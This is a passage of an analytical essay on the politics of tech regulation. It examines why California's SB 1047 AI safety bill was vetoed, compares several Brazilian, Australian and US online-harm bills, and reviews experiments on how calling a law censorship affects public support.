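| SIIA and CTA, 30 August | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
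| California Chamber of Commerce coalition, 6 September | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

A stricter reader might change a few entries in the middle columns. For example, the first R Street coalition gets a "yes" for federal lead only because it complained that the bill was out of step with a US Senate working group. But only one of the ten texts makes a free speech argument, and that text predates the amendments.

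All ten warned of damage to innovation or to California's economy. Lofgren cited Meta's recent decision not to release an advanced model in Europe because of the rules there. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered that people had also wrongly predicted that companies would leave when the state passed its privacy law. That is a good reply to the fear that companies will leave, but a company can stay in California and still hold back a model.

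Andreessen Horowitz made the most detailed argument about start-ups, but part of it was wrong. The firm said that at least three existing models already exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. It was counting the computing power used to train those models originally, but the clause it quoted was about the computing power used to fine-tune a model the bill already covered. The firm was right that the version it read set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Wiener then exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on it.

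The second R Street coalition called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet caused mass casualties by misusing such a model. This is a weak argument against a precaution, since Wiener wanted companies to act before the first case. Lofgren argued more convincingly that the tests and standards companies would need were still at an early stage. But she overstated this when she wrote that companies would have to adhere to guidance that did not yet exist. The final text only required developers to "consider" such guidance, and the federal standards agency, NIST, had already published a detailed draft.

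Lofgren also complained that the bill largely ignored misinformation and deepfakes. She and seven other House Democrats from California repeated the complaint in a letter to Newsom on 15 August, quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*. These critics wanted lawmakers to focus on harmful content, which is nearly the opposite of a censorship complaint.

OpenAI's letter mostly argued that the federal government should handle the risk of AI helping people build weapons, because it was a matter of national security. Wiener pointed out that Congress had passed almost no major technology laws in decades. He also said that OpenAI did not criticise any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was slightly unfair, because OpenAI objected to giving the attorney general and a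 new state board responsibility for weapons risks.

The open-source argument had the widest support outside business lobbies. Open-source AI developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download the model and change it. Meta, which released its Llama models this way, complained of "unrealistic obligations", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's aims but asked Wiener to rewrite it so that it would not harm people who build on open models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, said the bill would "shackle open-source development" and cripple academic AI research, Reason reported. Li was describing a loss of scientific freedom, which is related to free speech, but she did not accuse the state of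 suppressing opinions.

### Where free speech came up

Chamber of Progress put its First Amendment argument last among four objections. It wrote that the Supreme Court treats programming language as protected speech, and called the bill an unconstitutional "prior restraint" on creating code. A prior restraint is an official ban on speech before anyone publishes it, and US courts very rarely allow one. The term fits SB 1047 poorly, because the developer, not an official, would have made the initial decision about whether a model was safe to release. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) supported the bill and stressed that it had no licensing system.

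Chamber of Progress also signed the coalition letter of 27 August, along with NetChoice and the think tank TechFreedom, but the letter did not include the First Amendment argument. NetChoice has challenged several state internet laws on free speech grounds, so the signatories knew the argument. They may have thought it would not persuade Newsom, or that it would work better in court, where Chamber of Progress had predicted the bill would end up.

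Andreessen Horowitz called the bill unconstitutional, arguing mainly that it would burden trade between the states. The firm added that vague laws can also be unconstitutional. It cited two free speech rulings in a footnote to a remark about the chilling effect of unclear rules, but did not develop the point. After the veto, the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom for siding with "freedom to compute", a slogan about liberty but not about speech.

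Legal commentators took the censorship argument more seriously than lobbyists did. Three law professors who disagreed about whether the bill was good policy examined two versions of the argument in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024). One version starts from 1990s court rulings that treated computer code as speech. If code is speech and model weights are a kind of code, then a law that stops a company from publishing weights censors it. The professors replied that no human writes model weights or can read them, so weights hardly ever express anything. A state may also restrict publication because of what weights do, such as helping someone make a weapon. Courts have upheld similar restrictions even on source code, which programmers do write and read.

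The other version treats a model's answers as protected speech, so that a rule against releasing a model that explains how to make a bioweapon restricts speech. Salib and colleagues answered that the answers are not messages from the developer or the user, since a chatbot can state facts and opinions that neither of them holds. They accepted that users have some right to receive information and that the First Amendment gives some protection to tools for expression. They therefore expected courts to ask whether the bill served a substantial public interest without restricting more expression than necessary, and thought it would pass. They also agreed that courts would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government.

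Their analysis covered the June 2024 version, and because of the veto, no court had to decide the question. The argument is also weaker when the information is less dangerous. The final text included a catch-all for "other grave harms" of comparable severity, and state officials would have issued yearly guidance on preventing critical harms. That guidance had to concern critical harms and be consistent with guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute and NIST. Officials would therefore have had little room to turn it into a policy on misinformation, though a critic could fear that they would gradually use it to discourage lawful answers on controversial subjects.

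The most explicit censorship charge came from conservative media on 30 September, the day after Newsom vetoed the bill. NewsBusters' *California’s Gavin Newsom Makes SHOCK Decision on Google-Favoring AI Bill* (2024) called SB 1047 a "sweeping Big Tech censorship bill" and Wiener an "anti-free speech zealot", citing his remark that Twitter now housed "a zombie apocalypse army of hate". Its argument about the bill was less direct. It expected legal risk to push developers away from open models and towards closed ones such as Google's, which it accused of bias against conservatives.

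It is reasonable to worry that a law discouraging open models could leave users more dependent on what a few companies allow, because people can remove the filters from an open model but not from a closed one. But Google opposed the bill, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bill favoured the company. NewsBusters also urged readers to thank Newsom for supporting the First Amendment, which he had not mentioned.

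Lofgren and Eshoo urged the legislature to reject the bill, but in the same letter they praised its new public reporting requirements as a positive change. Opponents might instead have attacked the duty to publish safety protocols and audit reports as compelled speech.

### The jail claim and the end of open source

Two of the opponents' best-known claims were about criminal punishment and open-source AI. Both were based on real clauses in the bill, and the mid-August amendments removed the first problem and part of the second.

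Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, organised a letter in which dozens of founders wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false", according to *Lies and deception*, a blog post attacking Andreessen Horowitz's campaign. Until August, however, the bill did require companies to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury, and Chamber of Progress noted that perjury can bring up to four years in prison in California.

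SB 1047's perjury penalty would not have applied to a developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse, because perjury means swearing to something one knows is false. Andreessen Horowitz made the perjury objection more carefully than Y Combinator, arguing that executives would have to swear to estimates of very uncertain risks and could face prosecution over what they had left out. Wiener answered the objection by removing the penalty.

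The open-source claim began with the bill's shutdown requirement, which opponents called the "kill switch". A developer cannot shut down a copy that someone else has downloaded, so the original wording was incompatible with open models, as Accountable AI's *SB 1047* observed.

The post's author thought open models were worth protecting because they keep power from concentrating in a few AI companies. Andreessen Horowitz complained on 2 August that the definition of a shutdown still covered every large model, even those the developer did not control. Wiener and the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said the shutdown duty applied only to models the developer controlled, and the final text made this explicit.

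Lofgren had warned that nobody would build a product on a model whose developer could shut it down at any time. Under the bill's final text, this concern no longer applied to downloaded copies, but it still applied to businesses that use a model through the developer's servers.

The more serious problem for open source was responsibility for altered copies. Someone who modified a large model cheaply had no duties under the bill, while the original developer still had to take reasonable care that such copies did not enable a critical harm. The California Chamber of Commerce compared this to holding an engine manufacturer responsible for any vehicle that others built around its engine. The comparison leaves out that the bill required only reasonable care and excluded harms that the developer's model had not caused or materially enabled. Still, a company cannot recall published weights or stop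 others from removing the safeguards, so cautious lawyers might well have advised against publishing the most powerful models.

The first R Street coalition described the bill's likely effect fairly accurately. It conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open-source model, and predicted a gradual phasing out of open-source AI near the frontier. That would be a substantial loss, but much smaller than the end of open source.

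The AI company Anthropic proposed several of the August amendments after telling Wiener that it did not support the bill as it stood. According to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, Wiener moved the work of a planned new agency into an existing one and limited when the attorney general could sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic (2024) then wrote that its concerns about innovation had been "greatly reduced". Industry pressure therefore narrowed SB 1047, but the changes dealt with punishment, cost and enforcement, and none responded to a complaint about censorship.

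### Newsom's reasons

Newsom's (2024) veto message begins with California's economy. He wrote that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and credited its universities, its workforce and its "free-spirited cultivation of intellectual freedom". That phrase is the closest he came to mentioning free speech, and he used it to explain California's success, not to criticise the bill.

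Newsom then praised bills that the legislature had sent him that year on misinformation, deepfakes and other risks. He had signed several AI laws that month, including some on deepfakes. The deepfake laws limit what people may publish far more directly than SB 1047 would have, so if he had feared that AI safety rules would restrict speech, he would have had more reason to hesitate over them.

Newsom's main objection was to the thresholds, which limited the bill to the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The California Chamber of Commerce had made the same point three weeks earlier. Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.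 Business groups had likewise argued that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI rather than its development.

The two complaints are in tension. A law that also covered small models would have applied to many of the start-ups that opponents said they wanted to protect. In a reply published by his office, Senator Wiener objected that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Newsom's position is consistent if he thought computing power was a poor measure of danger. But his remark about basic functions was inaccurate, because the bill would have required developers to test models and protect them against critical harms, not to seek approval for each ordinary use.

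Newsom took a middle position on how much evidence regulation requires. He agreed with Wiener, and disagreed with those who called the risks theoretical, that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he rejected rules that were not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He cited the work of the federal AI Safety Institute and his own agencies, and on the day of the veto he announced that he had enlisted leading experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

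He rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing "I disagree" to anyone who thought that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI. He added that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. He did not mention open source, start-ups, jail or the kill switch, which opponents had raised more than anything except innovation, though he may still have had them in mind.

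### Party, donors and the governor's own interests

Newsom also had political reasons to veto the bill, which his veto message did not mention. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker and a San Francisco Democrat, called it "well-intentioned but ill-informed". Eight House Democrats from California also urged a veto. Their opposition let Newsom reject a prominent Democrat's bill without appearing to side with Republicans or with Silicon Valley alone.

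Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an angry opinion piece on an AI news site, stresses money and ambition. It reports that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom, and that Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor with stakes in several AI companies, reportedly worked hard to kill the bill. It also argues that Newsom could not risk alienating them if he wanted to run for president. The lobbying was real and Newsom had a motive, but this is not direct evidence of why he vetoed the bill.

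Newsom's earlier remarks suggest that he needed less persuading than that account implies. At a 2024 symposium in Berkeley, he warned that California could put itself in "a perilous position" if it over-regulated or chased "a shiny object". The California Chamber of Commerce quoted this warning when it asked him to veto the bill. The lobbyists may have strengthened a doubt he already had. Supporters also had influence, with backing from a Hollywood actors' union and polls that they said showed strong public support.

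Newsom did accept some rules for large AI models. A year later he signed SB 53, a bill by Wiener that relied mainly on transparency and left out SB 1047's shutdown and audit requirements. The change fits his stated objections only in part, since SB 53 also used computing power to decide which models it covered, and it fits the industry's complaints about liability better.

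## Same country, same accusation, different result

California's SB 1047 failed although hardly anyone called it censorship, while opponents of Brazil's PL 2630 attacked it almost entirely as censorship. Comparing the two bills tells us little about the effect of the accusation, because California and Brazil differ in almost everything that decides a bill's fate. Britain and Brazil are also hard to compare, because a British government with a majority can normally pass what it wants, while a Brazilian government has to gather votes bill by bill.

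Comparing two bills from one country is a fairer test, because the parties, newspapers and legislative rules stay nearly the same, and often the same people make the accusation. Under what John Stuart Mill called the method of difference, if two cases differ in only one feature and have different outcomes, that feature is probably part of the cause. No two bills match that closely, so comparing a pair only narrows the list of possible causes.

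If opponents called two bills in the same country censorship and only one passed, the accusation alone can't explain the difference. But we can't conclude that the accusation had no effect on the bill that passed, because nobody knows how that bill would have fared without it.

Brazil offers the closest match because Senator Alessandro Vieira wrote both PL 2630 and the child protection bill PL 2628, and the deputies elected in October 2022 dealt with both. Sóstenes Cavalcante, who received the 2023 document about banned Bible passages, led Bolsonaro's party in the Chamber by 2025. He told Agência Pública that technology lobbyists now come to his party whenever a bill threatens their interests, and that he had met them at least ten times. One important change was that Hugo Motta, who had blamed untrue narratives for the failure of PL 2630, replaced Arthur Lira as speaker in February 2025.

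### Felca's video and the child protection bill

The Senate approved PL 2628 in November 2024, and the bill then waited in the Chamber. On 6 August 2025 Felipe Bressanim Pereira, a YouTuber known as Felca, published a video about people who made money from sexualised images of children and about the platforms that spread them. It drew tens of millions of views within days. The Chamber voted to fast-track the bill on 19 August and approved it on 20 August. The Senate accepted most of the Chamber's changes on 27 August, and President Lula signed the law on 17 September.

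According to SOMO, far-right influencers and some members of Congress called the bill "state control of the internet", and an online campaign renamed it the "PL of Censorship 2.0". Opponents objected most to its penalties, which could go as far as suspending a social network. Their campaign left out that suspension was a last resort, for grave risks to children or repeated violations.

The companies avoided the word "censorship" this time. Their lobbyists met lawmakers and offered technical suggestions, while Conselho Digital, an association whose members include Google and Meta, argued that providers would have an incentive to remove legitimate content. This was still the over-removal claim, and it had some basis, because the law requires services to take down material that violates children's rights once they are notified, without waiting for a court order.

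Campaigners for the law told SOMO that the companies supplied the arguments and the far right turned them into slogans. Similar arguments don't prove coordination, but two amendments are firmer evidence of a link. A pro-Bolsonaro deputy tabled them, one against the companies' reporting duties and the other against penalties for breaking the law. The news site Intercept Brasil examined the documents' metadata, which showed that a Meta lobbyist had written both. Neither amendment achieved its aim. The enacted law requires reports every six months from services with more than a million child users, and allows fines of up to 50 million reais per violation.

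Legislators did cut or limit other parts of the text:

- The Chamber's rapporteur, Jadyel Alencar, dropped the phrase "duty of care", a term that critics of PL 2630 had also attacked. The law refers instead to duties of prevention, protection, information and security.
- Only judges can suspend or ban a service. The regulator can issue warnings and fines.
- Only victims, their representatives, prosecutors and child protection organisations can send the notices that oblige a service to remove material, and journalism is exempt.
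- Regulations under the law may not impose mass surveillance or compromise freedom of expression.

The Chamber also loosened a ban on loot boxes, the paid random rewards in video games, but the Senate restored it. That dispute did not involve political speech.

Gabrielle Graça de Farias, a researcher at the Fundação Getulio Vargas in Rio, told SOMO that the companies "did not have time to spin it", and that any company defending itself looked complicit. The dates support her point about speed, since opponents of PL 2630 had almost three years after the Senate's vote to fight it. But the later bill's limits on removal notices and suspension also gave wavering deputies an answer to the censorship charge. Both houses passed that bill by symbolic vote, in which members don't record their names, so no roll call shows how many opponents gave way, or when.

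### The words that left the AI bill

In December 2024 the censorship argument had more success against part of another Brazilian bill, PL 2338, by Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco. The bill sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some, such as autonomous weapons, and requires impact assessments for high-risk ones, such as those used in hiring or public security. Its rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, belonged to Bolsonaro's party.

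His committee had already failed once to vote on the bill. In an opinion article for Brasil de Fato, Jonas Valente and Helena Martins blamed lobbying by technology companies and the national industry confederation, and resistance from the right. Platforms and some of Bolsonaro's supporters were attacking the duties covering content recommended by automated systems. On 5 December Gomes presented a new text, and the committee approved it by symbolic vote the same morning. The Senate's verbatim record of the meeting and an Agência Brasil report republished by Brasil de Fato show what he changed.

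| Part of the bill | Before 5 December | After |
|---|---|---|
| List of high-risk systems | Included AI used by internet services to select and recommend content | Entry deleted |
| Criteria for adding systems to that list | Included risk to "information integrity", free expression, the democratic process and political pluralism | Criterion deleted |
| Article 31, on generative AI | Developers had to find and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, information integrity, free expression and access to information | Article deleted |
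| Founding principles | Included information integrity | Kept |
| Article 77 | Did not exist | Added, to prevent readings of the law that restrict free expression |

Gomes cited free expression as his reason for the three deletions, and said the entry on internet services was also too generic. Marcos Rogério, the opposition leader who had proposed several of the changes, asked who would have the power to decide what was reliable, accurate or consistent. He warned of a "ministry of truth", as opponents of PL 2630 had. This was a fair question, because the old text would have let officials treat a system as high-risk for its effect on political debate, but didn't define a harmful effect.

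Senator Humberto Costa, of the governing Workers' Party, called the disagreement artificial. He argued that the bill concerned the people who make AI systems, not those who spread false news, and that someone who pays a system for an article should get accurate information. His argument works well for a wrong date or an invented quotation, but it doesn't settle who would judge a disputed political claim.

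Two of the passages deleted in the deal listed free expression among the things that regulators or developers had to protect, so the senators removed those protections in the name of free speech. Rogério read out one principle as an example of what he had kept out of the bill, but according to Agência Brasil, Gomes left it in. André Fernandes, a researcher at a Recife law and technology institute (not the deputy of the same name), thought the cuts had weakened the bill but might have little effect because that principle remained.

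Free speech was not the only reason for the deletions. Two days before the vote, *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), a statement by the digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil, warned of industry pressure to remove the rule on recommendation algorithms, which affected how platforms hold users' attention. A week earlier, Gomes had also removed most of the bill's protections for workers, including measures against mass layoffs, which did not require a censorship argument. But the list of main changes that records the deletions begins with an explicit ban on AI systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material, and no senator at the meeting called that ban censorship.

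The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024, again by symbolic vote, and three senators declared their opposition (Congresso em Foco). Unlike the British deletions of 2022, the Brazilian ones have not led to a law. On 9 June 2026 Motta put off a vote in the Chamber until he had an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro was still drafting his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). By July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*).

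The bill was still stuck on 23 November, according to *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* (Leitão, 2026), a newspaper column critical of the platforms. Leitão attributes the delay to a group of deputies aligned with the technology companies, and says they plan to postpone a vote and, if that fails, strip the text of its substance. The bill's copyright rules, which could make developers pay artists and publishers, give the companies a strong reason to delay it whatever happens to the clauses on speech.

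### Australia in November 2024

Australia's government lost one online bill and passed another within a week. The first would have given the communications regulator, ACMA, power to enforce industry codes on misinformation and to write its own standards if the codes failed. It covered content that was "reasonably verifiable" as false, misleading or deceptive and likely to contribute to serious harm, such as harm to an election or public health. It exempted news reporting and satire, and would not have let ACMA order a platform to delete an ordinary user's post.

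Opponents nonetheless called it a censorship bill, and Elon Musk called the government "fascists" over it in September. Their better argument was that platforms would remove too much. Facing fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide revenue, platforms would have had to decide quickly which claims were false, even on subjects like a new disease, where official advice can change. The House of Representatives passed the bill in early November, but Labor held only a third of the Senate's seats. On 24 November the communications minister, Michelle Rowland, withdrew it, saying there was no pathway through the Senate.

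The censorship charge was only one cause of the bill's failure. The Greens also refused to support it, because they thought it did too little about the platforms' business model. The conservative Coalition opposed it on free speech grounds, but in 2022, when it was in government, it had promised to give ACMA similar powers. By 2024 it probably had more to gain from opposition, although that year's bill also contained specific clauses that critics could attack.

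Rowland had introduced the other bill on 21 November. It set a minimum age of 16 for accounts on many social networks and required the platforms to enforce it, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Musk again alleged state control, writing that the bill seemed a "backdoor way" to control all Australians' access to the internet. He had a point about adults, who would also have to pass age checks, as they later did in Britain.

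The House passed the bill by 102 votes to 13 on 27 November, and the Senate passed it by 34 to 19 the next day. The Coalition, which had called for an age limit months earlier, voted for it after the government agreed that platforms could not insist on government identity documents. Meta, TikTok and X opposed the bill or its timetable. The public had one day to send written comments to the Senate inquiry, which left critics little time to organise. Australian parliamentarians barred a whole age group from holding accounts days after rejecting a bill that could not have made a platform delete a particular post.

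### Two American bills on online harm

In the United States, the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. It would have required platforms to design their services with reasonable care to prevent harms to minors, such as eating disorders, depression and compulsive use. Civil liberties groups feared that officials would use this duty against information for gay and transgender teenagers, and some conservatives feared they would use it against anti-abortion material. The bill didn't define harmful posts, so whether either fear came true would have depended on who enforced it.

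House Republican leaders cited free speech as a reason for holding KOSA back. Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported the principle but found the details very problematic. X helped the sponsors rewrite parts of the text in December 2024 and then endorsed it, but KOSA still died without a vote of the full House when that Congress ended. Senators introduced it again in May 2025, but the version that House Republicans took up that December had no duty of care. Technology companies had lobbied against KOSA for years, so concern about speech may not have been the House leaders' only motive.

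The Take It Down Act fared much better. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid notice. The Senate passed it unanimously in February 2025, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that the law would lead to censorship, and their case was strong. The 48-hour deadline leaves little time to check a notice, and the Act sets no penalty for false notices and gives people whose posts are removed no right of appeal. Trump told Congress that he would use the law too, because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. But Republicans who had called other platform rules censorship voted for this one, the first lady campaigned for it, and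 Meta, Google and X supported it. The politicians and companies that could have carried the accusation to a larger audience were supporting the law instead.

### What differed within each pair

| Bill | Main people it would protect | Judgment it would require about content | Time under attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL 2630 (Brazil) | The public in general | Which posts fall under many different crimes | Almost three years after the Senate's vote | Dropped |
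| PL 2628 (Brazil) | Children | Whether material violates a child's rights | Three weeks after Felca's video | Enacted |
| Misinformation bill (Australia) | The public in general | What is false and seriously harmful | 17 months after the first draft | Withdrawn |
| Minimum age (Australia) | Under-16s | None | Eight days after its introduction | Enacted |
| KOSA (US) | Minors | Which features worsen problems such as depression | More than two years | Stalled |
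| Take It Down Act (US) | People shown in intimate images | Whether the person consented | 11 months after it was first introduced | Enacted |

The bills that passed mostly had a narrow subject and victims who were easy to picture. None of them required officials to decide whether a political statement was true, and they moved faster. Britain's decision to drop the duties covering adults and keep those covering children fits this pattern, although a single government made both choices.

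KOSA stalled even though it was about children, so reluctance to vote against children doesn't explain the different results. KOSA's difficulty was that it required judging which material worsens a teenager's depression, and people disagree about that much as they disagree about what counts as misinformation. They rarely dispute that someone should be able to remove a naked picture of herself.

Opponents' success doesn't seem to depend on how directly a bill restricts speech. The Take It Down Act became law although it orders removals, while KOSA, which would have imposed a systemic duty about design, did not. The contrast was even sharper in Australia. Legislators may reasonably fear an open-ended power more than a strict rule whose limits they can see.

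Party support is harder to interpret because parties choose their positions partly by judging which arguments voters will accept. The Australian Coalition and the Republicans each backed the bill that passed, and that support may be enough to explain the results. But Republicans' silence about censorship may have made the Take It Down Act hard to attack, or they may have kept quiet because it already was.

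Three pairs can't separate these explanations, because the likely causes occur together. A bill about one kind of victim is easier to write quickly, and a bill that moves quickly gives opponents less time. By chance, a feature that has nothing to do with success and is equally likely to belong to either bill in a pair would still match the winning bill in all three pairs one time in eight. Someone who checked five such unrelated features would have almost an even chance of finding at least one that did. The pairs are also not a random sample, since people notice them because the results differ. And legislators learn, so they can avoid in a later bill whatever defeated the earlier one.

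### The "Censorship 2.0" bill that was about competition

Another Brazilian bill is harder to fit into the pattern. PL 4675, which the government sent to Congress in September 2025, would create a unit in the competition authority, Cade, to supervise the largest technology companies. Cade could forbid them to favour their own products and make them disclose how their search and recommendation systems rank content. The bill does not deal with child protection, and no viral video built support for it.

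Opponents attacked PL 4675 much as they had attacked PL 2630. In July 2026 lobbyists were invoking the earlier bill to keep PL 4675 off the agenda before the parliamentary recess, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Big techs usam PL das Fake News como fantasma contra regulação* (2026). Nikolas Ferreira, whose post about biblical teachings had spread widely in 2023, celebrated when the opposition got PL 4675 off the agenda in February and again in November. Leitão adds that 20 Republican members of the US Congress asked the White House to make the bill a priority in trade talks with Brazil. On 24 November the Chamber postponed the vote again, according to Altoé's *Câmara adia novamente votação do projeto de lei de mercados digitais* (2026).

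The Chamber passed the digital markets bill on 3 December, after rejecting amendments that would have let Cade supervise only companies it had already convicted, or given Congress the last word on which companies Cade could supervise. The Câmara dos Deputados lists these amendments in *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. The deputy Gustavo Gayer, of Bolsonaro's party, called the bill "PL da Censura 2.0", the nickname that opponents had used for the child protection bill. Campos (2026) reported in *Câmara aprova projeto que amplia poderes do Cade para regular big techs* that Gayer said the bill gave "Lula's Cade" power over what people could post.

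The text of PL 4675 contradicts Gayer. It bars Cade from imposing any obligation that violates users' freedom of expression, including obligations about content moderation. Motta pointed to that ban after the vote, in Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*. Such protections don't always work, and evangelical deputies attacked Silva's 2023 draft even though it expressly protected religious expression and the display of sacred books. Gayer's claim may have been easier to answer because PL 4675, unlike PL 2630, doesn't regulate content.

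PL 4675 had neither an obvious victim nor a quick passage, so it counts against two explanations. It fits the third, because it gives nobody the job of judging what is true. It also had advantages unrelated to its text. Motta wanted it passed, and the vote came two months after the October election, when deputies probably had less to fear from a social media campaign. Gayer blamed bought votes and intimidation, much as opponents of PL 2630 had done in 2023, but his statement offered no evidence. The censorship accusation may still have delayed the bill by most of a year, and the Senate has yet to vote on it.

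## Surveys and experiments on how wording changes support

Experiments are a better way to find out whether the word "censorship" changes people's minds than comparing pairs of bills, which can't show this. Researchers divide people at random, describe the same event or law differently to each group, and compare the answers. Because the groups are random, a large difference in the answers almost certainly comes from the descriptions.

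### The Klan on the local news

Many later studies build on *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997). In its first experiment, about 200 university students watched one of two local news stories about a rally by the Ku Klux Klan, the American white supremacist group. One story covered the rally as a free speech issue and the other as a disruption of public order. Students who saw the free speech story were more willing to tolerate the Klan, by a little over half a point on a seven-point scale. A second experiment, using a simulated electronic news service, gave the same result.

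Nelson and colleagues found that ideas about free speech and public order came to mind about equally easily whichever story students had seen, which suggests that the free speech story did not work simply by reminding them of free speech. The stories changed how much public order mattered to them. A frame can therefore work without telling people anything new, by changing the weight they give to things they already believe. An opponent who calls a platform bill censorship is trying to do the same, by making lost speech count for more than fraud or abuse.

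The political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault reported in 2004 that 85 percent of survey respondents would allow a hate group to hold a rally when the question stressed free speech, compared with 45 percent when it stressed public safety.

### Hearing both sides

In a real campaign, people usually hear more than one description. When Sniderman and Theriault gave people both arguments at once, most answered in line with the values they already held.

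In 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman asked one group to rate how convincing various arguments were, then gave other participants strong and weak arguments in different combinations. Two strong arguments on opposite sides roughly cancelled each other out. A weak argument had little effect no matter how often people saw it, and when it competed with a strong one, it could push people towards the other side.

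If that holds outside the laboratory, repeating the censorship charge shouldn't be enough, and the charge should work best where people find it convincing or hear no answer to it. British ministers answered it by pointing to child protection. Brazilians who followed the link on Google's homepage in May 2023 read only Google's side.

It also matters who is speaking. Hartman and Weber (2009) tested in *Who Said What?* whether a frame works better when its source shares the audience's ideology. They concluded that the match matters, although results were mixed when people met competing frames at the same time. PsyPost's *Trump's anti-free speech rhetoric increases support for censorship among his voters* describes an experiment with 1,305 American adults in which Trump's calls to restrict speech made his voters more willing to accept censorship. This is consistent with the Republican votes for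 the Take It Down Act, which Trump backed.

### Which posts people would delete

Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, studied legal but harmful content, the category that Britain's government fought over and then dropped for adults. In late 2021 they gave 2,564 Americans invented cases in which someone had posted falsehoods about an election, vaccines, the Holocaust or climate change. For each of 16 cases, participants chose whether to remove the posts or do nothing. The researchers randomly varied several features of each case, in what is called a conjoint experiment, to measure how much each feature affected these choices.

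People mostly chose to remove posts on every topic, from 58 percent of the time for climate change denial to 71 percent for Holocaust denial. They were 9 percentage points more likely to remove posts that had led to severe harm, such as deaths, than posts that had led to no harm. Who owned the account and which party that person supported made little difference. Republicans split about evenly on three of the topics and mostly left climate change denial up.

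Before seeing any cases, the same people had answered an abstract question about whether it was more important to protect freedom of expression or to stop disinformation from spreading. Forty-seven percent chose freedom of expression, but most of them still chose to remove Holocaust denial.

Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*, ran two experiments, with 5,130 and 3,734 participants, and found little support for moderating posts that insulted, demeaned or threatened people. Two of the researchers wrote in Good Authority's *Do Twitter users want Musk to censure or ban offensive or threatening posts?* that in all their experiments but one, most people wanted the post to stay online.

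Part of the explanation is probably the content, since an insult does less obvious damage than a false claim, which the researchers linked to several deaths. The answer options also differed. Kozyreva and colleagues asked people whether to remove the posts or do nothing, and asked separately about penalties for the account. Pradel and colleagues offered milder responses, including a warning label, which some people chose. The word "censorship" also leaves out milder responses, because it makes people think of deletion.

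In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025), 2,622 Germans and Americans judged invented hateful messages. They generally favoured deletion, but few wanted the author to lose their job, even in extreme cases. Participants in all three studies mainly judged what should happen to a post or its author. Someone can want a post deleted and still oppose a law that makes a regulator responsible for having it deleted.

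### The word itself

None of these experiments directly tested the censorship label by describing the same law as censorship to half the participants and as something else to the rest. The nearest classic result is from 1941, when the American researcher Donald Rugg compared two questions about public speeches against democracy. When asked whether the United States should "allow" them, 62 percent of respondents said no, but only 46 percent said yes when asked whether it should "forbid" them. The two answers support the same policy, but people were more reluctant to endorse the harsher verb, and "censorship" is a harsher word than "forbid".

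People mostly dislike the word "censorship" in the abstract. Kubin, von Sikorski and Gray, in *Political censorship feels acceptable when ideas seem harmful and false*, found that Americans say they oppose censorship but are willing to censor material they see as harmful and false, which often means their political opponents' ideas. *What we learned about free speech in 2025* (Zilinsky, 2025) describes the scenarios Kubin's team used. In one, somebody tells a child with a peanut allergy that the cookies contain no peanuts. In another, somebody posts views on foreign policy that the participant disagrees with. In a separate survey by Zilinsky and his co-authors, 74 percent of Americans called free speech a core value, but many backed penalties after reading about a particular threat.

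Supporters of a bill therefore have a reason to talk about one case, and opponents to keep the argument general. Felca's video gave supporters of Brazil's child protection bill such a case, but PL 2630 covered too many crimes for any single case to represent it.

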